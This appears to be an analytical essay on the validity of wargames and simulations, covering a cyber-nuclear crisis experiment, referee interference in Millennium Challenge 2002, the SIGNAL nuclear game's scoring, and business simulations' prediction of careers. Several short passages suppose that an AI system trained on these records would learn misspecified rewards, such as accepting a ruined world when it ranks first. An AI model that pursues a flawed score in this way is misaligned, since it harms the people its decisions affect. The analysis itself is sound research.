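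The effects of rank and game design are also hard to separate. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* recounts that in RAND's games of the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while social scientists playing a more realistic game showed restraint. Either the players or the realism could explain the difference. The Sigma game of July 1965 used middle-ranking officers and civilians of similar grade, according to the archive's summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. Schneider and Ganz still found the results of the Sigma series consistent as the players changed, which suggests that the scenario and the adjudication affected how the games ended more than cabinet rank did.

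### A cyber crisis played by 115 teams

Historical games usually change many things at once, and modern ones often do too. An article in War on the Rocks reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames it reviewed lacked adequate statistics and control games. The International Crisis War Game is an exception. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes twelve runs of it with 580 players. The venues included the Naval War College, sites in Norway and Argentina, and a virtual interface. Of the players, 71% were American, 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% had nuclear expertise.

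Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of an invented state whose equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. At random, the researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, told others that their own system was vulnerable to such a weapon, and did both or neither for the rest.

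| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Doubts about their own command system tended to make teams more careful about nuclear use, although many scholars had feared that such doubts would lead a state to strike before it lost control of its weapons. Some teams did respond dangerously, by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch. Confidence in the cyber weapon was the greater risk. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 39 relied at least partly on a cyber attack. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included one in their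 plans anyway.

Only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If half of the teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is roughly (1/2)⁹, or one in 512. The differences in alert are less certain, because with fewer than 30 teams in each group, a gap of 13 percentage points could easily arise by chance.

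In a small comparison within the study, 97.5% of online game participants correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who completed an identical survey version. This shows that players paid more attention, but not that they made the choices a cabinet would. Group discussion also affected some choices in a way that a survey of individuals would miss. One player acting as head of state reported that the rest of the team had "impeached" them for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

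The researchers gave up some of the realism that Schneider and her co-authors elsewhere claim for wargames so that they could compare runs. Teams faced no live opponent, made one plan for each scenario and never saw its consequences. Many wrote conditional plans for the neighbour's next move, which eased the researchers' concern that players would treat the crisis as a single decision. But because no one adjudicated the plans, the game produced only data on choices, with no outcomes against which to score the plans.

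## Millennium Challenge 2002 and the interests of those who run games

Unlike the cyber crisis game, Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American military exercise, had referees. They reversed most of a crushing defeat and later gave the enemy side its orders. People still argue about whether the referees were right.

### A test of a new way of fighting

U.S. Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that worked out how the army, navy, air force and marines should fight together, ran the exercise from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered it. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), an account based on interviews with most of the senior people involved, reports that the exercise took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. According to the command's final report, more than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations. Some moved real troops, aircraft and ships, while others fought inside a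 simulation made of 42 linked computer models.

The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and closer coordination would let American forces defeat an enemy quickly. The scenario was set in 2007. A Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell represented the United States, and a Red team of 90 represented a rogue commander in a country resembling Iraq or Iran.

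Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted the new concepts, led Red. He had also played the enemy in the command's exercise the year before, when referees told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue had never located them. The command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its concepts. Van Riper complained and received a promise that the next exercise would be honest. Shortly before it began, General Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly that Red could win.

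### The attack and the refloated fleet

Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper took this to mean an invasion was coming and decided to strike first. Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used lights instead of radio to direct aircraft on the ground, which left Blue little to intercept. Once the American fleet was in the Gulf, Red fired missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives made suicide attacks. Zenko reports that 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank in about ten minutes.

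The referees then restored most of the fleet. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) compares their ruling with a ship-by-ship assessment by a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience. The referees counted four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and listed as fully operational many ships that the officer had counted as casualties. According to Van Riper, they set the number of losses by asking how few ships Blue needed to continue. The Pentagon released part of his report only after an eleven-year review by five agencies (National Security Archive, 2024).

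### How the referees took over Red

On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. The referees planned to turn off any defences that survived. They also forbade Red to shoot at the transport aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Only Blue could start a fight on land at night.

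Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded, and the director refused because this didn't suit the character the designers had written for Red's commander. When Red asked again on 1 August, the referees refused, saying this time that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. By then Van Riper had resigned as commander, six days into the exercise, and was staying on as an adviser.

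The referees' control became more detailed as the exercise went on. On 5 August Blue calculated that it lacked the strength to take four disputed islands, so the referees had Red surrender two of them. Blue was also hunting Red's commander but couldn't find him in the simulation. The referees supplied his location every day until Blue killed him, as scheduled, on 9 August.

Blue achieved most of its objectives. The command's 752-page final report, as quoted by Zenko, acknowledges that the referees restricted Red until "the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed a Blue victory. It also attributes the early losses partly to Blue's use of familiar tactics. But the report used gentle language, describing the loss of a carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful", as Jones notes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

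### The case for the organisers

The organisers had very little time to train real troops. Kernan told reporters that September, in a briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), that the war in Afghanistan had left him only 36 hours with the large transport aircraft. If Red had contaminated a landing zone with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the organisers could do neither. Stopping after the fleet sank would also have left thousands of soldiers with nothing to do. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical account by a naval blogger, adds that early Red victories followed by a reset are fairly common in exercises.

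The attack also benefited from flaws in the simulation. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put the fleet within sight of Red's shore, whereas the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated defences because they had been shooting at civilian traffic.

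It is hard to say how many ships would have survived without these flaws. Van Riper's naval expert tried to correct for one of them, that some Blue missiles could not hit missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. But he did not also move the fleet back over the horizon. Naval Gazing, although hostile to Van Riper, points out that the official report does not attribute the losses to software faults.

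The starting conditions helped both sides. Blue's ships began the exercise already inside the Gulf, where Red could reach them, but the referees had prevented Red from harassing them on the way. Blue also had weapons that did not yet exist. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more ballistic missile interceptors than the navy would have owned.

Software faults can't explain why Blue's staff failed to expect the attack. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, said a new intelligence system had failed to warn them, and that he knew it was failing before Red struck. This was useful evidence against one of the concepts under test. The organisers did not ignore it. Zenko writes that officials told the press all 11 major concepts had been validated, but at the September briefing Kernan recommended only two of the four main ones and said the others needed more work.

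Van Riper also had an interest in the outcome. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic who wanted to win to expose the concepts' weaknesses. Much of what is known about the referees' orders comes from Van Riper's own report, although that report reproduces some of the referees' messages and the official report acknowledges the scripting. The organisers had good reason to refloat the ships so that training could continue, but that does not make Blue's later victory evidence that the concepts worked.

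### Who gains from a result

*The Three Witches of War Gaming*, by Downes-Martin (2014) of the Naval War College, describes three sources of pressure on a game's director: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who commissioned the game. Their interference can be well meant. Senior officers are used to being in control, and some were once good at designing games, but they may not notice how much a late change damages the results.

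A sponsor may want a game to support a programme it has already committed to. Joint Forces Command was testing concepts it had been developing since 1999, and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had visited to endorse the exercise. Van Riper quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as the "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept and did not include abandoning it. Money was also at stake. Cash told reporters that the armed services listened very carefully once political leaders said such experiments would affect budgets.

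Referees and directors depend on people who outrank them. Downes-Martin watched a senior leader and a sponsor's representative overrule the director of a major game and force changes partway through. The sponsor lost needed information and could no longer compare play before and after the changes. But giving in can be easiest for a director, because officers change jobs every year or two and the sponsor may have left before anyone discovers that the results are worthless.

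Players have reputations to protect. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, a report by Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) published on the Connections UK wargaming conference website, observes that military organisations resist games in which their own side can fail. Officers may fear that losing in front of superiors will hurt their chances of promotion, and those with enough rank may try to change the game. Downes-Martin saw a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it. Scoring rules can also create incentives, as in SIGNAL, an online nuclear game with a scoreboard.

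Losing a game does not always harm a career. Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy", and soon afterwards he became a four-star general. He joked that his superiors must have decided he had learned something. He later set up at least 20 red teams, which attack their own side's plans as an enemy would.

Downes-Martin compares wargaming with research fields where fraud occurs. In nearly all known cases of scientific fraud, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected exact replication. All three conditions can hold in a wargame, and nobody was going to spend another $250 million to replicate Millennium Challenge 2002. The 2017 report adds that these conditions do not prove that anyone cheated. The report relies on the considered opinion of 17 experienced practitioners, and Downes-Martin relies mostly on his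 own experience, so neither work can show how often interference happens.

The 2017 report recommends that sponsors play on the Red team and never on Blue or as referees, and that an independent board review the design and the adjudication. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's senior adviser took control of where Red kept its chemical weapons, which is the kind of interference this advice is meant to prevent. However, the report's definition of a valid game requires the sponsor to accept the game as valid. This is a weakness, because outcome validity can't depend on the approval of a sponsor who may prefer a flattering result.

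### The overruled umpire before Midway

Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, which Rubel used as an example of an ignored warning, is also a famous story of interference. In May 1942 senior officers played through the operation aboard the battleship *Yamato*, and Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome presided. In the game, American bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice and awarded them nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank but was back in service for a later game. A month later, in the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

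The evidence for the story is weak. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) traces it to a single witness, the naval aviator Fuchida Mitsuo, who published it in 1951. No records of the game survive, and Fuchida is unreliable. He claimed that Japanese aircraft were on deck, minutes from taking off, when American dive bombers struck. Wargame Space's *Divebombers, Mr. Rico! Zillions of 'em!* (2014) explains how the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully refuted this using flight records that show the carriers launching and landing defensive fighters until about ten minutes before the attack. Even so, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* repeats the wargame story as fact, in a version where the umpire himself rules the American move impossible.

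Ugaki may also have been right to reduce the hits. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle the B-17s from Midway hit no ships. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The reduction probably made the land-based attack more realistic, but it also removed a warning that the carriers were vulnerable.

Even accurate corrections can bias a set of results if referees make them only when their own side loses. Suppose that Blue should win 50 of 100 simulated battles. The computer model wrongly gives ten of those wins to Red and ten of Red's wins to Blue, so the errors cancel and Blue still has 50. A referee then reviews only Blue's defeats and correctly reverses the ten mistaken ones. Blue's total becomes:

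40 + 10 + 10 = 60

The referee made no mistakes, and the share of battles with the right winner rose from 80% to 90%. But the results now favour Blue by ten battles, and a system trained on them would learn to be overconfident.

### What an AI system would learn from the record

A training record usually lists each situation, the player's action and the situation that followed. If a referee has changed what followed, the referee's decision looks like a result of the player's action. A record of Millennium Challenge would show a fleet sailing close to a hostile shore, suffering a massive missile attack and continuing with most of its ships. A system rewarded for such results would learn that the risk was acceptable, even though the fleet continued because the referees needed the ships for the next stage.

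The same thing happened when Blue bombed a chemical weapons store on 5 August. According to Van Riper, the referees ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and caused no casualties. Kernan, apparently describing the same strike, told reporters that it would have had "horrific effects" on civilians. An AI system that learned from the recorded outcome would treat bombing a chemical store as safe.

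Interference also affects data on players' choices. After 29 July, the referees chose many of the moves recorded as Red's. A model trained to imitate Red's commander would learn to switch on radars when bombers were coming and to surrender islands that the enemy was too weak to take.

It would help if organisers recorded, for each ruling, the model's original result, the referee's change, the reason for it and who ordered it. Van Riper's comparison of ship losses does part of this for one battle, and Downes-Martin advises directors to document any change that superiors impose during a game. But developers couldn't simply restore the original results, because the computer model had its own faults and both sides made later decisions in response to the refloated fleet. Discarding everything after 29 July would leave only six days of a 23-day exercise, and the refloating happened during those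 six days.

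## SIGNAL, an online nuclear game with a scoreboard

SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands) is an online game in which a program, instead of a referee, applies fixed rules and keeps score. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, built it to find out whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games, which they believed to be the largest set of wargame data yet collected.

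### Three countries and five rounds

Three players govern invented countries called Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but receives extra resources and a bonus point. The designers avoided familiar shapes and colours because players had reacted to accidental resemblances to real places. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes people treating a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the land to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels.

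A game lasts five rounds, which players know from the start. In each round, players first mark up to 12 places where they might act and lay out up to eight cards for actions they might take. Rivals can see only whether a card is nuclear, conventional or for construction. Players also bargain in a chat window. Some proposed bans on the first use of nuclear weapons or asked a nuclear power for protection, but promises are not binding. Players then take turns playing one card at a time until all three pass, and the program calculates each player's income and food supply.

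Players are scored by rank on three goals, according to the *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020). They compete to have the most infrastructure, the most resources and the smallest loss of territory. On each goal, the best player receives two points, the second receives one and the last receives none.

A nuclear strike always succeeds, while an infantry attack succeeds between 28% and 97% of the time, depending on the target and its defences. The strike also ruins land for the rest of the game, which no conventional weapon can do. Nuclear cards still cost about as much as conventional ones. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues explain in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (2022) that a built-in penalty would have discouraged the behaviour they wanted to study, so they left players to develop their own rules about nuclear use.

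Almost anyone could play SIGNAL. The World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019) announced public sessions starting on 15 May 2019. According to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, the team found players through social media, mailing lists, meetups and campus events. The team also used Berkeley's experimental laboratory and Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online jobs for pay. The designers sought out students and national security staff too, but the players were not a sample of people who make nuclear decisions. A game took about an hour. The 425 games had 1,275 places for players, but people could play more than once, so there may have been fewer individuals.

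### Low-yield weapons in the game and in a survey

In 209 of the games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the other 216, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroy a single hexagon, and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse weapons made up less than 4% of nuclear use, so the comparison is mostly about low-yield weapons.

The smaller weapons made no significant difference to how often someone used a nuclear weapon. The regression results imply that this happened in 152 of the 209 games without the smaller weapons and 158 of the 216 games with them, 73% in both cases. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding them runs from a decrease of about 8 percentage points to an increase of about 9, so the games rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Bethany Goldblum told Popular Science that the team needed more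 data to narrow the uncertainty.

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about a similar crisis. A rival country planned a military base in a neighbouring state, a cyberattack of unknown origin followed, and then the respondents faced a nuclear threat. They advised their leader at each stage and could recommend as many responses as they liked. All had high-yield nuclear weapons available, and half also had the smaller ones.

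| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon | 73% | 73% |
| Nuclear-armed players who used one first | 36% | 37% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked a nuclear option first | 9% | 15% |

These percentages follow from the article's regression coefficients. The second row best matches the survey, because a game counts as nuclear if either of two armed players uses a weapon, whereas each survey respondent answers alone. That row still understates players' willingness to use a nuclear weapon first, since only one player in each game can do so. The article also reports nuclear use by individual player, but those figures appear to count each game's result twice, so they don't show how many players used a weapon.

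In the survey, low-yield weapons nearly doubled support for nuclear use, but the game showed no sign of such an increase. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimated effects, which is about 3.5 times its standard error on the log-odds scale.

Part of the gap may come from the list of answers, which gave respondents with the smaller weapons more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum looked at what respondents ranked highest, the effect shrank, and for the top choice it was no longer statistically significant. Respondents also gave up nothing by recommending a nuclear option, whereas players in the game had to spend resources to use a nuclear card and risked a reply.

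The scoring may explain some of the remaining difference between the survey and the game. In reality, low-yield weapons appeal mainly because they kill fewer civilians, and survey respondents may have considered this. SIGNAL's players lose units of population, but the scoring doesn't penalize indiscriminate strikes. Both methods showed some sign that people use small weapons in place of large ones. In the survey, the share recommending a high-yield weapon fell from 33% to 20% when smaller ones were available. The fall in the game was slight and not statistically significant.

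### Nuclear use in the last round

Since players knew that the fifth round was the last, Reddie and Goldblum repeated their analysis without each game's final round. They used logistic regression, which estimates the logarithm of the odds of an event. The constant in each model describes the games with only high-yield weapons. For whole games it is 0.981, which converts to a probability as follows:

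1 / (1 + e^(−0.981)) ≈ 0.73

Without the last round, the constant is 0.437, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61, or 127 games with nuclear use instead of 152. So in 25 games, players first used a nuclear weapon in the last round. Since 82 games had reached that round without nuclear use, the risk in that round was 25/82, or about 30%.

The risk in earlier rounds depends on how long the games were. Suppose that every game ran for five rounds and that the risk, r, was the same in each of the first four. The chance of getting through all four without nuclear use was 82/209, or 0.39, which gives:

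(1 − r)⁴ = 0.39, so r ≈ 0.21

On these assumptions, the risk rose from 21% per round to 30% at the end. But some games were shorter, because the researchers accepted any that lasted at least three rounds. If every game had stopped after four rounds, the earlier risk would have been about 27% per round, and the rise would have been small.

Assuming equal risk may also understate the effect. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, report preliminary results showing that games that began peacefully tended to stay peaceful. Players in games without nuclear use after four rounds were probably more cautious than the rest, so their risk of nuclear use should have been below average. A rise to 30% among these players would be a bigger change in behaviour than the comparison with 21% suggests.

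However, the same calculation for the games with smaller weapons shows no rise. By the end of the next-to-last round, 142 of those 216 games had gone nuclear, and 16 of the remaining 74 did so in the final round. The risk was about 23% per round in the earlier rounds and 22% in the final one. For all 425 games together, the figures are 22% and 26%, a difference that chance could easily produce. SIGNAL is therefore only weak evidence that people attack more when they know a game is about to end.

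The rules may have limited the effect. Players take turns within the last round, so a victim who has already laid out a nuclear card and marked a suitable target can still retaliate. Only the last strike of the round is completely safe from retaliation, although Reddie and Goldblum describe the round as having no opportunity for retribution.

Earlier experiments also give reason to expect some effect. In a centipede game, two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing sum of money, which ends the game, or passes. Whoever has the last turn does best by taking, so the other player should take one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first turn. Letchford and colleagues cite experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1992) in which people did not follow this logic strictly but became more likely to take as the end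 approached.

The designers knew that a fixed ending let players strike in the last round without retaliation, but they kept it because SIGNAL also exists as a board game, which had to fit into scheduled events. An online game could end at random instead. With a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round, games would last five rounds on average, and players could never be sure that a strike would go unanswered. AI systems may also respond to deadlines, but evidence from people cannot establish how.

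### Winning by losing less

Ranking players can reward them for destruction. Suppose Green's towns and bases are worth 10, Purple's 12 and Orange's 8, so Green gets one point for second place. If Green destroys Purple's towns and bases worth 3, Purple drops to 9 and Green moves into first place, which earns it two points although it has built nothing. If Purple then does the same to Green, Purple finishes with 9, Orange with 8 and Green with 7. The three countries have lost a fifth of their combined value, but they still get three points in total.

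A real leader would count the loss of a city as a loss even if the enemy had lost two. The scoreboard is partly realistic, since governments do care about their power relative to rivals, and a SIGNAL player who loses more than half of their territory can't win. Retaliation can also push an attacker into last place. But if all three countries suffer equal damage, the ranking stays the same and nobody's score falls.

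The designers chose relative scoring to create conflict without forcing anyone to fight. Two players can also gain by allying against the third. Orange, which had no nuclear weapons, won about as many online games as each of its nuclear-armed rivals. Relative scoring suits a game about escalation, but it is less suitable for measuring how often people would escalate, because it gives players a reason to attack that a government may not have.

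Players also know when the game will end, which adds to this. A nuclear weapon ruins land for the rest of the game, which is a serious loss in the first round but affects only the final ranking in the fifth. A real government would still have to feed the survivors the following winter and live beside the country it had attacked. An hour-long game with strangers also gives players little chance to earn a lasting reputation, which makes them less likely to create their own rules against nuclear use, as the designers hoped they would.

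Reckless choices in a game hurt nobody, and Reddie and colleagues argue that a game's consequences matter only as much as players care about the outcome. Some SIGNAL players did not care about the official outcome. Letchford and colleagues saw people try to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. If a game with a prankster met the other conditions for inclusion, it counted as nuclear just as a game would if someone had weighed the risks carefully.

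The lack of real harm can't explain the 73% by itself, because the Pentagon's Cold War games caused no real harm either, and the officials who played them usually refused to use nuclear weapons. Those officials differed from SIGNAL's players in experience, and their games did not reward rank on a scoreboard. Nobody has tried to separate these explanations by having the same people play SIGNAL under both relative and absolute scoring.

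### Whether real stakes change choices

The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, some with real prizes and some with imaginary ones. Multiplying the real prizes by 20 or more made people choose the safer lottery more often, but multiplying the imaginary prizes made little difference. People who only imagine large stakes may therefore underestimate how cautious they would be if the stakes were real.

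Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high payment for performance. The most common result was no change in average performance, although payment often made people's behaviour less variable. Payment helped most in tasks where extra effort improves the result. This suggests that prizes in SIGNAL might reduce random play without changing what a typical serious player does.

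Neither result shows how someone would behave with millions of lives at stake, because no laboratory can create such stakes. Holt and Laury's result is at least consistent with the officials' restraint. But their subjects chose alone between gambles with known probabilities, while the danger in a crisis depends on how a rival reacts. A frightened leader might become more careful, or might strike early to avoid being struck first.

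Real stakes make a game more realistic only if the players stand to lose what a leader would lose. Paying SIGNAL's players to win could make the game less realistic. If destroying a rival's towns is the easiest way to finish first, a larger prize would encourage more destruction.

Survey respondents have even less at stake. Reddie and colleagues point out that they face almost no consequences and tend to describe their ideals instead of what they would do. That may be true in general, but it doesn't explain this survey well, since two-thirds of the respondents with smaller weapons recommended nuclear use.

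### The designers' case for comparisons

War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* suggests as a rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best method for questions whose answer is a number. SIGNAL's designers wanted a number, but it was the difference between two sets of games, not the probability of nuclear war. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, argue that a wargame played only once has no control group and that its referees may favour a sponsor. SIGNAL avoids both problems because the researchers can repeat the game with one change at a time and a program applies the rules.

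This answers much of the criticism well. The scoreboard, the known ending and the cheap nuclear cards were the same in both sets of games, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the two sets. If someone complains that 73% is absurdly high, the designers can reply that they never offered it as a forecast. The experiment has strong internal validity as a test of how low-yield weapons affect play in SIGNAL.

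The game provides weaker evidence about what small nuclear weapons do elsewhere, because a distorted setting can change the size of an effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that under SIGNAL's rules 60% of people would use a nuclear weapon of any size, 10% would use only a small one and 30% would use none. Adding small weapons would then raise nuclear use from 60% to 70%. In a setting that did not reward destruction, the shares might be 10%, 30% and 60%, and adding small weapons would raise nuclear use from 10% to 40%. The scoreboard can therefore hide an effect, because hesitant people become willing to use large weapons when destruction earns points. Even a sound comparison between conditions in the game could mislead a government deciding whether to buy small weapons.

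SIGNAL's data show a hint of this sensitivity. Low-yield weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2% with the last round included and by 24% without it. Neither figure is statistically significant, and the change may be noise, but the comparison between games with and without these weapons can be trusted on its own only if the rule for ending the game has little effect on it.

Who plays could also matter. In a letter to *Science*, researchers at RAND argued that data from the public are not useful for understanding international conflict and that players need expertise in geopolitics. Andrew Reddie told Popular Science that they might be right but had no data to support the claim. Reddie and Goldblum's results were mixed. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use a nuclear weapon first, though the result missed the usual standard of significance. Each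 additional player with experience of national security work raised the odds that a game would include a high-yield strike by about 40%. They tested many characteristics in many models, so a few such results would appear by chance. The results also provide little evidence about how cabinet ministers would act.

For training an AI system, SIGNAL's records have an advantage over those of Millennium Challenge, because the program logged every message and move, including cards that players laid out and then withdrew, and no referee changed the results afterwards. But a system rewarded for its final rank would learn to accept a ruined world as long as its own country was the least ruined. Developers could have a new system play with absolute scoring and a random ending, but they couldn't correct the recorded human choices this way, because people made them to win under the original rules.

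## Management simulations and later success at work

Nobody followed SIGNAL's players to find out whether the winners made good decisions elsewhere. Business school students, however, have run simulated companies for decades, and a few researchers later asked former players how their careers had gone. Their studies are the closest human evidence on whether skill in a game that lasts an hour or a week carries over to work years later.

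### Business students five years on

*A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) followed 142 final-year business students. Each student ran a company alone in the game The Business Management Laboratory, competing against seven rival companies and making decisions once a week for ten weeks. The researchers ranked the companies in each group of eight by earnings, return on investment and return on equity. These results made up 55% of the course grade, so the students had a reason to try.

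Five years after graduation, 82 of them returned a questionnaire. An index of their game results correlated 0.27 with salary and 0.19 with job satisfaction. The correlations with promotions (0.16) and with percentage growth in salary (0.19) were also positive but not statistically significant. With only 82 people, even the salary correlation is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.46.

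Wolfe and Roberts had lost the addresses of 35 students, and another 25 did not reply. The researchers found no significant differences between those who replied and the rest, but nobody knows what the missing 60 were earning by then. If many of the 60 were strong players with disappointing careers, the real correlation is lower than the reported one.

An earlier study, *External Validation* (Norris and Snyder, 1981), found no significant relationship between game grades and promotions, salary growth or the number of levels between the graduate and the chief executive. Norris and Snyder wrote to 100 graduates who had played a simpler game five years before, and 54 replied. The students had played in teams, so a weak player in a good team received a good grade. A study of 54 people would also fail to detect a true correlation of 0.25 more than half the time, so this result doesn't contradict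 the later one.

Wolfe and Roberts then studied team play in *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (1992). They randomly assigned 159 students to companies of four or five people in the same game they had used before. Afterwards the players ranked their teammates on seven points, including leadership, influence on decisions and likely career success. The researchers sent the players questionnaires twice a year, telephoned those who didn't answer, and traced some through their parents. They lost only 17 people in five years.

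A player's average ranking by teammates correlated 0.32 with promotions and 0.22 with income, but it had no relationship with job satisfaction. The teammates had watched the player work for weeks, and the ranking did not include the company's profits. People who impress their fellow students may later impress their managers, whether or not they make good decisions.

### Running a town or a shirt factory

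Psychologists have built simulated organisations to study how people make decisions. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began this work in the mid-1970s. In their best-known simulation, Lohhausen, the player is mayor of a small town for ten simulated years. More than 2,000 connected variables represent the town's activities, according to *Complex Problem Solving*, a review of the field.

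Tailorshop, which Dörner also designed, is small enough for a laboratory session. The player manages a shirt factory for 12 simulated months and tries to raise the company's value. *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011) describes a version with 24 variables. The player sets 12 of them directly, such as the number of workers and the advertising budget, and can influence others, such as demand, only indirectly. The player cannot see three of the variables.

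Tailorshop players don't know how the variables are connected, and each month's decisions affect the months that follow. If a player cuts advertising in March, costs fall at once, but demand may not fall until April, by which time the player has also hired four workers and raised the price of shirts. The player then can't easily tell which change caused the drop. Varying one thing at a time would help, but *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving* points out that the simulation has too many variables for this in the time available. Players have to act on assumptions about cause and effect that they can't check.

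Most people manage the simulated factory badly. In *Beyond IQ* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011), employees of various companies practised for six simulated months and then managed the factory for twelve. On average, the company's value rose in fewer than three of the last eleven months.

The obvious way to score the game is by the total change in the company's value. Researchers can instead count the months in which the value rose, which prevents one freak month from dominating the result. The two scores can rank players differently. Suppose one player gains €1,000 in each of ten months and loses €50,000 in the eleventh. She scores ten out of eleven on the count but ends €40,000 down. A second player loses €2,000 a month for eight months while building up the factory, then gains €20,000 in each of the last three. He scores three out of eleven but ends €44,000 up.

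The two scores often disagree in practice. Among the 158 employees in the measurement study, their correlation was only 0.13. The count correlated more strongly with performance at work, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Using the count to compare employees is therefore defensible, but an AI system trained on it as a reward would learn to avoid investments whose returns come late.

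### Tailorshop and the supervisor's opinion

The 158 employees worked for different companies around Heidelberg, and their average age was 43. Only 6% were managers or senior officials, while 40% worked in services and sales. Their supervisors answered five questions about each person, on things such as competence and quality of work. The count of good months had a correlation of 0.19 with these ratings and no significant relationship with income.

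Intelligence might explain the result, since a clever person could do well both in Tailorshop and at work. Danner and colleagues measured intelligence with a standard test of reasoning about patterns, and it had a correlation of 0.31 with Tailorshop performance. After they controlled for intelligence, the link between Tailorshop and supervisors' ratings was 0.22, no smaller than before.

This happened because intelligence was unrelated to the ratings in this group. Supervisors may have compared shop assistants with other shop assistants and engineers with other engineers, which would hide any advantage that intelligence gives across occupations. A sample in which intelligence does predict the ratings would be a stricter test of the simulation. Kersting (2001), whose study Danner and colleagues summarise, had such a sample of 73 policemen. Their scores on a simulation of this kind correlated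 0.37 with their supervisors' ratings, and 0.29 after he controlled for intelligence.

*Beyond IQ* covers 173 employees, apparently including most of the same people, so it is not an independent check. But the employees did everything twice, about five months apart, and also operated a simulated spacecraft, which let the researchers estimate general skill at such simulations with much of the measurement error removed. That skill correlated 0.86 with intelligence, so about a quarter of the variation in skill was not explained by intelligence. This remaining variation still predicted supervisors' ratings, but intelligence alone accounted for the link between simulation skill and a combined measure of income, social status and education.

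*The Incremental Contribution of Complex Problem-Solving Skills* reports somewhat different results. In this 2019 study of 671 employees in several countries, problem-solving skill explained 3% of the variation in salary and 7% of the variation in job complexity beyond what intelligence and education explained. It did not improve predictions of rank.

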